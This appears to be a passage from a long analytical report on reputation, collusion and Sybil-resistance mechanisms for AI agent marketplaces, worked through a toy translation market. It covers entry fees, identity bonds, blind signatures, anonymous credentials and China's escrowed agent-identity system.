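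The effect is less clear when independent sellers remain. Ivaldi and colleagues show that a seller with a share s of the market will collude only if δ is at least 1 − s. The operator of Alder and Birch has two fifths of sales, so it needs a δ of only 0.6, but Cedar has one fifth and still needs 0.8. The sham competitor therefore makes its operator more willing to collude without changing Cedar's incentives. It also hides from buyers and regulators how few businesses are competing.

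Limiting each operator to one identifier would end sham competition. But it would also prevent Cedar from undercutting the cartel under the name Gorse, so prices could rise or fall.

### What buyers gain from an open log

People usually defend transparency because it lets buyers compare offers. Overgaard and Møllgaard explain why this might break up a cartel. A price cut is profitable only if it attracts customers, so sellers are more tempted to undercut one another when buyers are better informed. If Cedar had cut its price to $8 and no other buyer had noticed, it would have sold one job and made a profit of $3 instead of $5.

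Well-informed buyers make it more tempting for a colluding seller to undercut its rivals, but they also make retaliation harsher, because the rivals can win those customers back. In Overgaard and Møllgaard's model, better information raises the threshold for collusion, making it harder, if the temptation grows proportionally more than the losses from a price war, and lowers the threshold if the losses grow proportionally more. Overgaard and Møllgaard report that policy writers generally expect well-informed buyers to strengthen competition, but note that full transparency may not be best in a market with only about two to five sellers.

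Price information that reaches buyers tends to reach rival sellers too. Overgaard and Møllgaard therefore call the ideal, in which buyers know everything about prices and sellers know only their own, largely a caricature. In Denmark, concrete prices rose even though buyers could read the same published prices as suppliers.

AI agents may make a partial separation easier. A buyer's agent can compare current prices by asking every seller for a quote before each job, so it doesn't need a public history of past prices. A rival posing as a buyer could also collect quotes, but it would not learn what Cedar had charged everyone else. Comparing prices is therefore a weak reason to log every completed sale. The case for publishing ratings is much stronger, because buyers can't get them by asking the seller.

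Openness might also help new sellers compete. *Blockchain Disruption and Smart Contracts* (Cong and He, 2018) studies ledgers that many computers maintain together. Smart contracts, programs that carry out agreed terms automatically, can make up for a buyer's lack of information about a seller. This encourages entry and competition. But the computers have to receive some information about transactions to agree on them, and sellers could use it to collude. Cong and He conclude that such ledgers can sustain a wider range of market outcomes, and discuss separating the record-keepers from the users.

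That separation would make little difference in the translators' case, because their log is public. Dogwood can read Cedar's prices without helping to maintain the log. The record-keeper would also have to publish less, perhaps only each seller's standing.

### Whether the detective work is too hard

Maymin (2026) argues in *Markets are competitive if and only if P ≠ NP* that collusion fails in complicated markets because sellers can't do the necessary computing. The paper links this to an open question in computer science, whether P = NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. If P = NP, every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Basu and Sabin (2026) reported in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that the question was still publicly unsettled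 in late November 2026, although AI companies had just published proofs about a related problem. Most computer scientists expected that P ≠ NP.

In Maymin's model, firms see one another's prices and sales but not the state of demand. The agreed prices may depend on demand, so an unusual price might be a response to demand or a breach of the agreement. Maymin proves that telling these apart is at least as hard as any problem in NP. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a market. Each firm stands for one condition in the puzzle and sells an extra unit if the state of demand satisfies it, so working out whether any state of demand could explain all the sales means solving the puzzle. Maymin concludes that sufficiently patient firms can collude if P = NP, but not if P ≠ NP and the detection problem in the actual market is one of the hard cases.

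The proof gives buyers less protection than this suggests. In Maymin's market, every firm is supposed to charge the same price whatever the demand, and everyone can see the prices. A cartel could therefore catch a cheat by comparing prices, without having to explain anyone's sales. The same is true of the translators, because anyone can see when one charges $8 instead of $10.

Cheating would be harder to detect with thousands of products whose agreed prices moved with hidden demand. Maymin shows that even then, patient firms can sustain partial collusion with a method that identifies cheating correctly more than half the time. Maymin concedes that a simple rule, such as matching the market leader's price, may be enough in simple markets.

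Another of Maymin's results, the "transparency paradox", is that more precise data make cheating easier to detect, because fewer states of demand could explain what sellers observe. This result doesn't depend on whether P equals NP. It is close to Stigler's argument and assumes that the data show which firm charged each price. If a log left that out, the cartel couldn't fully make up for the missing information with any amount of computing.

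*Too Noisy to Collude?* (Zhang, 2025) examines the opposite policy, in which a regulator deliberately lowers the quality of the data available to pricing algorithms. A reputation log could do this to prices and leave the ratings exact, but the number of ratings would still reveal Cedar's second job. The market could publish only the percentage of good ratings, but then buyers couldn't tell a seller with one satisfied customer from a seller with a thousand.

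## Theory: entry fees and identity bonds

Newcomer dues deter whitewashing by treating every new seller poorly at first. A market can instead charge a fee for each new pseudonym and treat its holder well from the first day. Friedman and Resnick call an entry fee the simplest way to restore full cooperation in their game.

### How large a fee has to be

A player in that game gains 1 by cheating. With probability 1 − α it is still there in the next round, and if it wants a clean name it has to pay the entry fee F again. Some players mind paying more than others. Let λ be the loss that a player feels for each unit of money it pays, with λ = 1 for a poor player and values near 0 for a rich one. Cheating and then re-registering stops paying when

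(1 − α)λF ≥ 1.

With α = 0.1 and λ = 1, the fee has to be about 1.11. Keeping the old name after cheating is no better, because the next partner defects, for an expected loss of 1.8. An honest player can easily afford the fee, since ten rounds of cooperation bring in 10. Because players no longer have to mistreat newcomers, the market avoids the 5% loss that dues would cause at this turnover rate.

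In the translation market, cheating saves $5, so the fee F must satisfy 0.9 × F ≥ 5, which requires at least about $5.56. This equals the dues, which were the difference between the usual $10 price and the newcomers' price of $4.44. The discount goes to the newcomer's first buyer, while the fee goes to whoever runs the registry. A market could also combine the two by setting a $3 fee and letting newcomers charge up to $7.44. Similarly, under the whitewash-proof rules in *Social Norms for Online Communities*, newcomers can safely start with a higher score when a new name costs more.

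A single entry fee can fail when players value money differently. In Friedman and Resnick's example, λ is the utility a player loses per unit of money paid, and it is 1 for poor players and 0.01 for rich ones. A rich player experiences a fee of 1.11 as a loss of about 0.01, and would pay it after every round of cheating. Deterring rich players takes a fee of about 111, but a poor player would earn back only 10 of that over an average stay, so the poor don't join.

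The same reasoning shows how unequal players can be before a single fee stops working. The poorest player will join only if the fee is at most 1/(αλ), using that player's λ. The richest will behave only if the fee is at least 1/[(1 − α)λ], using the richest player's λ. One fee can meet both conditions only if the poorest player's λ, which measures how much they mind paying, is at most (1 − α)/α times the richest player's. This limit is 99 when 1% of players leave each round, 9 when 10% leave, and 4 when 20% leave.

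Differences in job size have a similar effect. If an agent charges $1,000 to translate a long manual and would save $500 by not doing the work, it takes a fee of $556 to deter the agent from cheating. A seller of $10 jobs would lose money by paying that fee, because it earns only about $50 in its whole stay.

An obvious response is to charge different operators different amounts. *Trusted Ticket Systems and Applications* objects that a uniform price for identities deters entry, and proposes pseudonyms whose price the issuer can vary. Friedman and Resnick doubt that price discrimination can help. The registry would have to know who is rich, and a rich operator can register through a new company with an empty bank account. *Anduin* (2026), a proposal for rating agents from their existing payment records, accepts that deposits and similar measures make fake identities expensive, but argues that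 heavyweight safeguards cost too much in markets where payments are tiny.

### Giving the fees back to members

An entry fee is a transfer, so it need not make the players poorer as a group. Friedman and Resnick consider dividing each round's fees equally among the players from the previous round. With F = 1.11 and a tenth of the players new each round, every member would receive 0.111 a round. Someone who stayed for the average ten rounds would recover the whole fee. Whitewashers would pay again for each new name, and everyone else would benefit.

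They see two problems with this. Members who had lost interest would have a reason to stay just to collect the payments. And people who expected a short stay would lose out, since two rounds return only 0.22 of the 1.11. The first problem looks worse with AI agents, because an idle program costs almost nothing to keep registered. An operator could buy a hundred identifiers, leave them idle, and profit from each one that lasted more than ten rounds. Giving the fees to charity, or letting the registry keep them, avoids both problems but leaves the poor to bear the full fee.

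Sharing the fees among incumbents would also pay them for each new competitor. If they had any say over the fee, they would have a reason to set it high.

An operator pays the entry fee only once for each Sybil identity. Alder's operator would pay $5.56 for Birch and could then write as many fake ratings as it liked. *SoK* (2026), a survey of economic infrastructure for agents, describes how Kleros, a service that uses jurors to settle disputes, instead selects jurors in proportion to the money they have staked. A person who splits $100 among ten identities therefore has the same total chance of selection as before. A log could likewise weight ratings by stake, but the richest operators would then have the most influence.

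### Bonds need a judge

An identity bond is a deposit that an honest seller gets back. If each translator deposits at least $5, somebody checks every job, and a seller who delivers gibberish loses the deposit, then cheating gains nothing. Unlike dues and fees, a bond can deter even an operator that plans to shut its agent down after the current job, provided that the market keeps the deposit until someone has checked that job.

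Bonds are also easier on poor players than entry fees are. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a bond of 100 would deter a rich player. If tying up money costs 0.1% a round, the same bond would cost a poor player 0.1 of the 1 they earn each round. The poor player must still raise the 100, so a lack of credit could keep them out.

Friedman and Resnick discuss bonds only in a footnote, because somebody has to decide who misbehaved. Forfeiting a deposit takes a single ruling that binds both sides, and they noted that people on the internet often distrust central authorities. A registry, by contrast, can collect an entry fee without knowing anything about the payer's conduct. Buyers read the log later and draw their own conclusions, which may differ.

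A smart contract can move the money automatically, but it can't assess the quality of a translation. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes that agents post a bond before accepting high-consequence tasks and lose it if an independent AI overseer finds that they acted maliciously or negligently. The paper adds that AI judges would themselves need protection from manipulation.

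*A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (Qazi, 2026) relates the accuracy of audits to the penalty needed to deter cheating in networks that pay independent providers for services such as data storage or wireless coverage. The deposit that a cheating provider forfeits plus the value of the reputation it loses must total at least Δ/ε. Here Δ is what the provider gains by cheating, and ε, the detection gap, is a cheating provider's chance of failing an audit minus an honest provider's chance of failing it.

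The formula gives the following bonds for the translators, assuming a gain of $5 and no effect from reputation. The failure rates are invented.

| What the cheat delivers | Cheats who fail | Honest sellers who fail | Smallest bond that deters | Honest seller's expected loss per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 95% | 1% | $5.32 | $0.05 |
| Careless work | 80% | 5% | $6.67 | $0.33 |
| Plausible work by a cheaper model | 15% | 5% | $50 | $2.50 |
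| Work the judge can't tell apart | 5% | 5% | none | – |

In the third row, wrongful forfeitures take half of an honest seller's $5 profit. In the last row, no bond works, and Qazi proves that this holds for any scheme in which the judge only passes or fails the work. Checking only one job in ten multiplies the required bond by ten. Wrongful convictions also become ten times rarer, so an honest seller's expected loss stays the same, but the seller has to lock up ten times as much money.

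Qazi expects the third and fourth rows to be a particular problem for AI services. Networks can check data storage with cryptographic proofs, so modest deposits are enough there. They can only check samples of an AI model's output, and the detection gap shrinks as cheap substitutes get better at imitating the real model. Most of the penalty then has to come from lost reputation. In one of Qazi's examples, a network that checks where its equipment is needs a total penalty of 20, but the deposit can't exceed 10. The network makes up the difference by paying providers about 10.5 less while they are on probation.

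Relying on reputation makes whitewashing possible again, because a provider on probation can leave and register again under a new identity. Qazi therefore requires the total cost of re-entry to exceed the benefit of escaping probation. That cost includes the price of a new identity, the forfeited stake, and the income the provider forgoes while its old deposit remains locked. Long lock-ups discourage re-entry only up to a point, and they also deter honest newcomers. Qazi also assumes that each piece of hardware can have only one identity, since otherwise a provider could keep a spare. An AI agent that sells translations isn't tied to a particular machine, so its operator could keep a second bonded identifier in reserve.

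Many markets have no auditor and rely on complaints. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, design a penalty for a platform that can observe only how many buyers complain. The penalty lowers a seller's reputation, but a bond would face the same difficulties. A penalty that rises with every complaint hurts honest sellers, because some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. The penalty therefore starts only when the complaint rate is slightly above the usual rate of mistaken complaints.

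They also assume that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less, so the same lie draws fewer complaints as a seller's reputation rises. To compensate, they make the penalty for each excess complaint about 4.6 times as heavy for a seller with a perfect reputation as for one with none. The platform can't check this figure from complaints alone, because it never learns which buyers a seller misled.

### When a good name is worth cashing in

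Gatta and colleagues study how large a bond has to be when a seller can build up a good reputation and then exploit it. They describe a reputation with two numbers between 0 and 1. The level is the seller's average rating, and the maturity measures how much evidence supports it. Together they determine v, the volume of business that buyers entrust to the seller. In the paper's numerical work, v is the square root of the product of level and maturity, so a seller with perfect ratings but a maturity of 0.25 gets half as much business as it would with a maturity of 1.

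The bond in this model is a fixed share κS of the seller's volume. In each round the seller receives one of two payoffs:

- by working honestly, fv − aκSv − c(q)
- by cheating, (θ − κS)v − κR

Here f is the fee an honest seller earns per unit of volume, a is the cost of tying up one unit of money for a round, and c(q) is the cost of working at quality q. A seller that cheats steals a share θ of the volume, loses the bond, and pays κR to start selling again. It then has to rebuild from a lower reputation, under either a new identifier or the damaged old one.

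If we ignore the cost of quality and compare the two payoffs for a seller with a perfect reputation, they are equal when

κS = [θ − f − κR/v(1,1)] / (1 − a),

where v(1,1) is the volume of a seller with full level and maturity. Gatta and colleagues call this the myopic staking threshold, because it leaves out everything that happens after the current round.

Suppose a cheat can steal half of the volume (θ = 0.5), an honest seller earns a tenth of it (f = 0.1), restarting costs 0.02, the top seller's volume is 1, and tying up money costs 5% a round (a = 0.05). The threshold is then (0.5 − 0.1 − 0.02)/0.95 = 0.40. With a bond of 40% of volume, the seller gets 0.08 whether they work honestly or cheat. Honest work brings in 0.10, less 0.02 for the locked money, and cheating brings in 0.50, less the 0.40 bond and 0.02 for the restart.

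This figure is too low if honest work is costly or the judge is unreliable. A seller who spends 0.03 on quality would need a bond of 43% of volume. The formula also assumes that every cheat loses the bond. If only half did, the bond would have to be 0.38/(0.5 − 0.05), or 84% of volume, which is more than the seller could steal.

40% is far too high for a patient seller. Let β be the weight the seller puts on the next round's income. At β = 0.9, an honest income of 0.1 a round is worth 1 in total, twice what the seller could steal. As long as its reputation lasts and quality costs little, the seller would stay honest without a bond. Gatta and colleagues note that β is closer to 1 when customers arrive more often, so busy agents should be easier to keep honest.

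### Why reputation can raise temptation

Sellers with the best reputations have the most to lose by cheating, but also the most to steal, because buyers trust them with more business. Gatta and colleagues show that when reputations change very slowly and there is no bond, the temptation to cheat rises with reputation if θ exceeds f/(1 − β). Here θ is what a cheat takes, once, from each unit of volume, and f/(1 − β) is what an honest seller earns from that unit over all future rounds.

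Their baseline has θ = 0.7 and f = 0.06. At β = 0.9, the honest income is worth 0.6 per unit, so temptation rises with reputation. At β = 0.95, it is worth 1.2, and a better reputation makes the seller safer. A bond can reverse the result at β = 0.9. With a = 0.03, the turning point is a bond of about 14% of volume by their formula.

They also solved the full model on a computer, using 300 values each for level, maturity and quality in the main runs, and measured the share of all possible reputations at which cheating is the best choice. Larger bonds and greater patience generally reduced this share. In a run with very slow updates, a sufficiently large bond eliminated cheating. The formulas for slow-changing reputations closely matched the full solution when each round changed a reputation by 0.1% of the gap between old and new evidence, but became less accurate as updates grew to 10% and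 20%.

More surprisingly, cheating was generally less attractive when a cheat had to restart under a new identifier than when it could continue under the old one, because the old identifier's long record limited the damage from one terrible rating. Whitewashing can still do harm, but this result suggests that a log should let proven fraud outweigh a long history of good ratings. Otherwise, a cheat may be able to continue under its old name.

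Bonds can also make honest sellers work less hard. In the example above, the 40% bond cuts what the seller earns on each extra unit of volume from 0.10 to 0.08, so the extra volume that better work attracts pays a fifth less. Gatta and colleagues prove that the seller's most profitable level of effort never rises, and may fall, as the bond grows. They recommend the smallest bond that still deters cheating, and suggest reducing its cost by paying interest on the deposit. If the cost of locking up money exceeded the fee, honest work would lose money, and they suspect that raising the bond further could then increase cheating.

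### How fees affect a cartel

Neither remedy hides a persistent identifier. Dogwood can still follow Cedar from one round to the next, and Cedar will probably keep its name longer because a new one costs money.

A fee can also protect a cartel from entrants. Suppose the five translators are colluding at $10 and a sixth seller with the same costs is considering entering the market. It could undercut them and earn nearly $25 once, before a price war ended everyone's profits. Or it could join the cartel, where six sellers sharing five jobs would each earn about $4.17 per round, or $41.67 over an average stay of ten rounds.

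| Entry fee | Largest saving from cheating that it deters | Profit of an entrant who undercuts | Profit of an entrant who joins the cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.56 | $5 | $19.44 | $36.11 |
| $30 | $27 | −$5 | $11.67 |
| $60 | $54 | −$35 | −$18.33 |

The $5.56 fee is enough for these jobs and keeps nobody out. A market that also handled larger jobs might choose a $30 fee, which would admit only entrants who intended to keep prices high. A $60 fee would deter even those entrants, but not a much more efficient seller. A seller that could translate for $3 could keep charging just under $5 and still make money after the others had cut their prices to cost.

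Losing entrants matters because the prospect of entry makes collusion harder. With a 50% chance of entry in each round, the five sellers' threshold for δ was 0.89. If a fee reduces that chance to 10%, the same reasoning from Ivaldi and colleagues' model gives a threshold of 0.82. A cartel with δ = 0.85 would fail at the 50% chance of entry but survive at 10%.

The fee also applies to Gorse, the second identifier that Cedar's operator might use to undercut the cartel in secret. At $3 profit a job, Gorse recovers a $5.56 fee on its second job and a $30 fee only on its tenth. By the tenth job, the cartel may have noticed a newcomer selling at $8.

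### What a bond tells rivals

A bond that honest sellers get back is less of a barrier to entry, but it can reveal more. If every seller has to deposit 40% of its turnover and the deposits are public, anyone can calculate a seller's turnover by dividing its deposit by 0.4. In round 2 Cedar sold two jobs at $8, so its deposit would rise from $4 to $6.40. Even if the log hid all prices and sales, Dogwood could work out that Cedar had taken in $16, and could then use Cedar's two new ratings to work out the price. If sellers had to increase their deposits before taking on more work, Dogwood would learn of Cedar's plans in advance. Gatta and colleagues don't discuss this risk, since their model has only one seller.

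A bond of the same size for everyone would hide turnover, but it would have to be large enough for the biggest jobs. Setting bonds by turnover band is a compromise. A $20 bond for any turnover up to $50 would hide Cedar's increase from $10 to $16, but a seller with only $10 of turnover would have to deposit twice that amount.

Bonds could also give a cartel a cheaper form of targeted punishment. In round 3, Dogwood gave up $3 to deprive Cedar of $5. Suppose instead that Cedar has a $50 bond. Dogwood's operator uses a buying agent to buy a translation from Cedar for $8, then falsely complains that it is worthless. If the judge believes one such complaint in four, Cedar loses $12.50 on average. Tomašev and colleagues would allow forfeited bonds to go either to an insurance pool or to the harmed party. If the money goes to the complainant, Dogwood profits by $4.50 on average.

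Tomašev and colleagues also propose forfeiture of stakes as one possible penalty for collusion. They would search transactions for signs of price-fixing among supposedly independent agents. This might work against sellers who exchange messages about prices. It is riskier when the only evidence is that five sellers all charge $10, because they might have arrived at that price without any agreement, and punishing them wrongly would add to the costs of honest trade.

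### Refundable, private and pooled deposits

One reply to the objections about entry is to make the fee refundable. An entrant who deposits $30 and gets it back on leaving can undercut the cartel and keep nearly all of the $25 profit. But if the market refunds everyone, whitewashers lose only the use of their money while it is held. So the refund has to depend on good conduct, and a judge has to decide what that means. A rule against "disruptive pricing", for example, would let the cartel take a price cutter's deposit.

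Private deposits address a different problem, which is that a payment on a public blockchain may reveal who made it. The source of the money might show buyers that Elm and Fir have the same operator, but it might also show the cartel who is behind Gorse. *AetherWeave* (Alpturer, Doumanidis and Zohar, 2026) describes a way to break the link between payment and payer for computers looking for one another on a network. Each computer makes a deposit of a fixed size and proves cryptographically that it owns one of the deposits, without showing which. If it exceeds its quota of requests by signing two conflicting lists in the same round, the signatures reveal a secret that lets anyone destroy its deposit.

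This hides both the source of the deposit and the owner's turnover, since all deposits are the same size. Each computer still has a lasting public key that others can recognise, so Dogwood could follow Cedar in the translation market. The penalty needs no judge only because a machine can prove that two lists conflict, which it can't do for a bad translation.

Crapis and Buterin's *ZK API Usage Credits* proposes a way for customers to pay anonymously for requests to an AI provider, and deals with both kinds of misconduct by splitting each customer's deposit in two. Anyone who can prove mathematically that a customer used the same credit twice may claim the first part. The provider can order the destruction of the second part if it decides the customer broke its rules, for instance by asking for help building a weapon. The provider can't keep that money, so it has no financial reason to make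 false accusations, and a public record of these orders lets outsiders check how often it issues them.

Destroying the money wouldn't stop Dogwood, whose aim is to hurt Cedar. It would cost Dogwood $8 to make Cedar lose an average of $12.50. One reader of *ZK API Usage Credits* also asked what would prevent customers from reporting themselves and recovering the first part before the provider had collected its payment, and suggested a delay during which the provider could object. Another pointed out that the initial deposit is still a public transaction, which may be traceable to a person through the identity checks at a currency exchange.

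Sellers could also guarantee one another. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* rejects money fees because they exclude researchers with few resources. Instead, an existing member can vouch for a newcomer by locking up some of its own reputation, which it loses if the newcomer is found to be a Sybil identity or colluding. Each member can vouch for only a limited number of people a year. This may suit researchers, who don't compete on price. Among the five translators, the cartel could keep out anyone likely to undercut it by refusing to vouch for them. The proposal partly avoids this by also accepting confirmation from an institution or proof that the newcomer is a real person.

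An outside insurer might be a better guarantor in a competitive market. It could post one large public bond for all the translators and privately charge each one a premium based on that translator's turnover and record. Rivals would see only the total, and a translator with little money would pay a small premium instead of raising the whole deposit. The insurer would need a way to recognise operators who came back under new names. Translators would also have to trust it not to disclose their turnover.

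## Cryptographic designs: credentials that hide or limit identity

Fees and bonds make a second pseudonym expensive, but Friedman and Resnick also designed a way to prevent players from getting one. Their proposed intermediary would give each player a single free pseudonym per market, which they call a once-in-a-lifetime identifier.

### One free name and no replacement

Players may still use ordinary, disposable names, but everybody defects against those names. Players treat holders of once-in-a-lifetime identifiers in the way that worked when names were fixed. A cheat therefore stands to lose more under its old name than it gained, and nobody will ever cooperate with it under a disposable one. This leaves players no reason to cheat or to use disposable names, so newcomers can enjoy full cooperation from their first round. The stable value, which was lower when players could change names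 freely, returns to 1.

The scheme also works when players value the payoffs differently, which a single entry fee would not. A player who cares ten times as much about the payoffs gains ten times as much from cheating, but also loses ten times as much from the punishment. Joining is free, so the scheme doesn't keep out poor players.

In the translation market, Elm's operator saves $5 by sending gibberish. If buyers then avoid Elm for one round, the operator has a 90% chance of losing a $5 profit. That is an expected loss of $4.50, slightly too small to deter this. Avoiding Elm for two rounds raises the expected loss to $8.55, which is enough. An honest newcomer can charge the full $10 for its first job, whereas dues would have lowered the price to $4.44.

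However, a name is worth only the future profit it brings. A translator can expect nine more rounds on average, or $45 of profit. Even a permanent ban wouldn't stop it from taking $1,000 to translate a long manual and then skipping the work to save the $500 it would cost, so large jobs would still need a bond.

### Signing a name without seeing it

Friedman and Resnick use a blind signature, which lets the intermediary certify a name that it can't read, so operators don't have to trust it with a list of who holds which name. They compare the method to an envelope with carbon paper inside. The player seals a letter containing its new name in the envelope and puts its real signature on the outside. The intermediary checks that signature and signs the unopened envelope, and the carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter.

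The electronic version uses arithmetic in place of the envelope. This example uses RSA, a common type of signature, with unrealistically small numbers. The intermediary publishes 55 and 3 and keeps 27 secret. After each calculation, everyone keeps only the remainder from dividing the result by 55.

1. Cedar's operator creates a new pair of keys for this market. The public key, which will be its pseudonym, is 13.
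2. The operator picks a random number, 2, and cubes it to get 8. It multiplies 13 by 8 to get 104, which leaves a remainder of 49. It sends 49 to the intermediary and signs the request with the key for its legal identity.
3. The intermediary checks that signature and looks up whether this operator already has a certificate for the market. If not, it records the request and signs the 49 by raising it to the secret power 27, which leaves 14. It sends back the 14.
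4. The operator divides 14 by its random number, 2, and gets 7. This is the intermediary's signature on 13.
5. Anyone in the market can check the certificate by cubing 7. The result is 343, which leaves a remainder of 13, the pseudonym.

The intermediary has seen 49 and 14, while the market sees 13 and 7. A different pseudonym could also have produced 49 with a different random number, so the intermediary's records don't reveal which pseudonym it signed. Because the intermediary signs blindly, it needs a separate signing key for each market. Otherwise, an operator could collect certificates meant for ten markets and use them all in one.

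The intermediary may still guess from the timing which pseudonym belongs to which operator. If Cedar's operator asks for a certificate on Monday and the only new seller of the month appears on Tuesday, the match is obvious. Friedman and Resnick suggest waiting a random length of time before using the certificate. The delay hides an operator only if others collect certificates in the meantime, so the wait could be long in a small market. An operator might do better to collect certificates for many markets well before it needs them.

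Blind signing also makes it hard to replace lost keys. An honest operator that loses its key needs a new name, but the intermediary can't cancel the old one because it doesn't know which name belonged to that operator. If the intermediary replaces keys on request, Elm's operator will falsely claim to have lost its key to get a new name. The intermediary could charge for replacements, but this would amount to an entry fee for honest operators that lose their keys.

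Other designs hide more from readers of the log, or let an authority uncover the operator. They differ in which sales a reader can link:

| Design | Sales in the same market | Sales in different markets | Who can find the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-per-market pseudonym with a blind signature | Linkable | Unlinkable | Nobody, from the certificate |
| Anonymous credential | Unlinkable | Unlinkable | Nobody, from the credential |
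| Escrowed identity, as in China's system | Linkable | Linkable if the markets compare records | A legal authority, with data from two agencies |

### Proving that a bad sale was someone else's

An anonymous credential lets a seller use a new name for every sale and still prove something about its record each time. *BLAC* (Tsang, Au and colleagues, 2010) presents one designed for websites such as Wikipedia, which may want to block vandals without identifying them. A translation market could also use this design.

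A group manager, the equivalent of Friedman and Resnick's intermediary, checks each operator and issues it at most one credential. The credential contains a secret number x that even the manager doesn't know. The market keeps a blacklist of "tickets" from sales that went badly. To make a sale, the seller needs x, its credential, the market's name and the current blacklist. Everyone also uses a public function H, which turns any text into an unpredictable number.

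1. The seller checks every ticket (sᵢ, tᵢ) on the blacklist by calculating H(sᵢ, market)ˣ. If the answer is tᵢ, the ticket is its own, and it disconnects.
2. Otherwise, it picks a random s and calculates t = H(s, market)ˣ. The pair (s, t) is its ticket for this sale.
3. It sends the ticket with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement has three parts: the seller holds a valid credential containing some x, it made t with that x, and tᵢ ≠ H(sᵢ, market)ˣ for every ticket on the blacklist.
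4. The market checks the proof against its current blacklist. If the proof is valid, the market admits the seller and stores the ticket.
5. If a buyer later complains and the market agrees, it adds the ticket to the blacklist.

Small numbers show why this works. Suppose that Elm's secret is 5 and Cedar's is 4, and that everyone keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. For Elm's bad job, H gave 2, so t was 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 9. The blacklist now contains a ticket with 2 and 9. If H gives 3 for Elm's next attempt, its new t is 3⁵ = 243, which leaves 13 and looks unrelated to the 9. But Elm also has to prove that 2 raised to the power of its secret doesn't leave 9, and it can't, because 2⁵ does leave 9. Cedar can prove this about its own secret, since 2⁴ is 16. With numbers this small, anyone could find Elm's secret by trying every possibility, so real systems use numbers hundreds of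 digits long.

When Elm's proof fails, the market learns only that some blocked seller tried to come back. The market can forgive a seller by deleting its ticket after a week or a month. Tsang and colleagues also extended the proof so that a market can allow a few bad sales and block only sellers with, for example, three tickets on the list. Because the calculation includes the market's name, a ticket from one market is normally useless in another. However, they describe a way for markets to share blacklists, which would have the same effect as a wider arena.

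Checking the whole blacklist before every sale takes more work as the list grows. *zk-promises* (Shih, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes later systems in which users check only their own last n tickets. Everyone must use the same n. If n is small, the service must either limit how often people use it or stop everything while moderators catch up, and neither would suit agents that trade all day.

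### How a rating reaches an anonymous seller

A blacklist sorts sellers into acceptable and unacceptable, but buyers may also want to know which of two acceptable sellers is better. The scheme in *Signatures of Reputation*, by Bethencourt, Shi and Song, lets users collect votes under one-time names and later prove how many different people voted for them. If Alder hired Birch a hundred times, Birch would still have only one vote from Alder. Votes can only add to a reputation, which is a weakness in a market, because Elm could send gibberish to everyone and keep all the votes it had earned.

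An exact score can also identify its owner. If Cedar is the only seller with 37 votes, proving that it has exactly 37 reveals which seller it is. Bethencourt and colleagues therefore let users prove that they have at least any lower number of votes, and suggest rounding down to a power of two, so Cedar would prove that it has at least 32.

Zhai, Wolinsky and colleagues (2016) built *AnonRep*, a message board that also handles negative votes. Several independent servers keep a list of users' permanent keys and encrypted scores. At the start of a round, each server in turn shuffles the list and transforms the keys, which produces a list of one-time names with scores beside them. Each user can find only its own name on that list. Users post messages and vote on them, and the servers then add up the votes and run the shuffle backwards to update the permanent list. As long as at least one server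 is honest, nobody can match the two lists.

With 10,000 users, a server needed about a minute of computing for each round, and a user needed less than ten seconds to prepare a vote. With 100,000 users, the server's time rose to about 15 minutes. Splitting the users into 20 groups cut this to 50 seconds, but each user was then anonymous only within a group of 5,000. Zhai and colleagues also added a version that hides scores, because a user with 1,000 points would stand out if everyone else had fewer than ten.

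Another limitation is that one-time names last for a single round, which might be a few minutes or a day, and voting closes when the round ends. A buyer who discovers a month later that page 40 of the translated manual is nonsense can no longer file a complaint, because the translator's name from that round has expired.

Shih and colleagues solve this with callbacks, which let a service change an anonymous user's record after the user has gone. Their example is Wikipedia, but the steps would be much the same for translators:

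1. The seller keeps its own account record, with its score and a list of open tickets. A public board holds only a cryptographic commitment to the record, which hides the contents but stops the seller from secretly changing them.
2. At each sale, the seller gives the market a new random ticket and proves that it has added the ticket to its list.
3. If the buyer complains, the market posts the ticket on a second public board with an instruction, such as "subtract 3 points".
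4. Before its next sale, the seller has to look up its open tickets and carry out any instructions that it finds. It then proves that it has done this recently, say within the last 24 hours, and that its score is still high enough.

Each version of the record has a serial number, which the seller reveals when replacing that version, so the seller can't return to an older record with a better score. In tests, a server checked a proof in under 4 milliseconds, and users produced one in less than a second under realistic conditions.

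A 24-hour allowance is long for software. If Elm does one job an hour, it could cheat 24 buyers and save $120 before it has to acknowledge the first complaint. In their example, Shih and colleagues allow users with low reputations one edit a day and others ten. A similar limit on sellers would be another form of newcomer dues. The market could also shorten the allowance, but sellers would then have to check for complaints more often.

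Tickets also expire. Until they do, the seller's computer holds a list of its own recent actions, which someone could obtain by hacking or with a subpoena. A short expiry limits what they would find but gives buyers less time to complain. All of this is still at the research stage. *Artiifact (code) for zk-promises* (2025), the programmers' own release, warns that the software is full of security holes and is only for measuring performance.

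### Names that an authority can trace

Nobody can trace Elm's operator through an anonymous credential, which is a problem for a buyer seeking a refund. An escrowed identity keeps the operator's name from everyone in the market but lets an authority recover it. In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe a national system of this kind in China. They work for organisations that built or run the system or manage related registries, and the lead author has a financial stake in it.

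An individual first has their identity checked, including by a face scan, by a service of the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry then gives the State Information Center, a public institution under the national planning agency, a reference number for that person but not their name. The person can link any number of agents to this number without another face scan. For each agent, the center issues a credential showing that the agent is linked to a verified person. Companies go through a separate business registry.

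The ministry therefore knows which person holds each reference, and the center knows which agents are linked to it. To trace an agent, a legal authority must get the reference from the center and then the name from the ministry. He and colleagues call this split-knowledge binding. They acknowledge that law and procedure, not cryptography, keep the two halves apart, and that the Chinese state can compel both agencies. Each agency may log its own step, but no overseer can currently combine the logs to review a complete trace. People aren't notified when the authorities trace their agents.

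The paper predates the public launch, which the authors expected in the third quarter of 2026, and contains no measurements from use. They plan to report data later, including how many agents people link, how much misuse occurs and how often authorities trace someone. They note that zero traces wouldn't prove that the system deters misuse, because few people might be using it.

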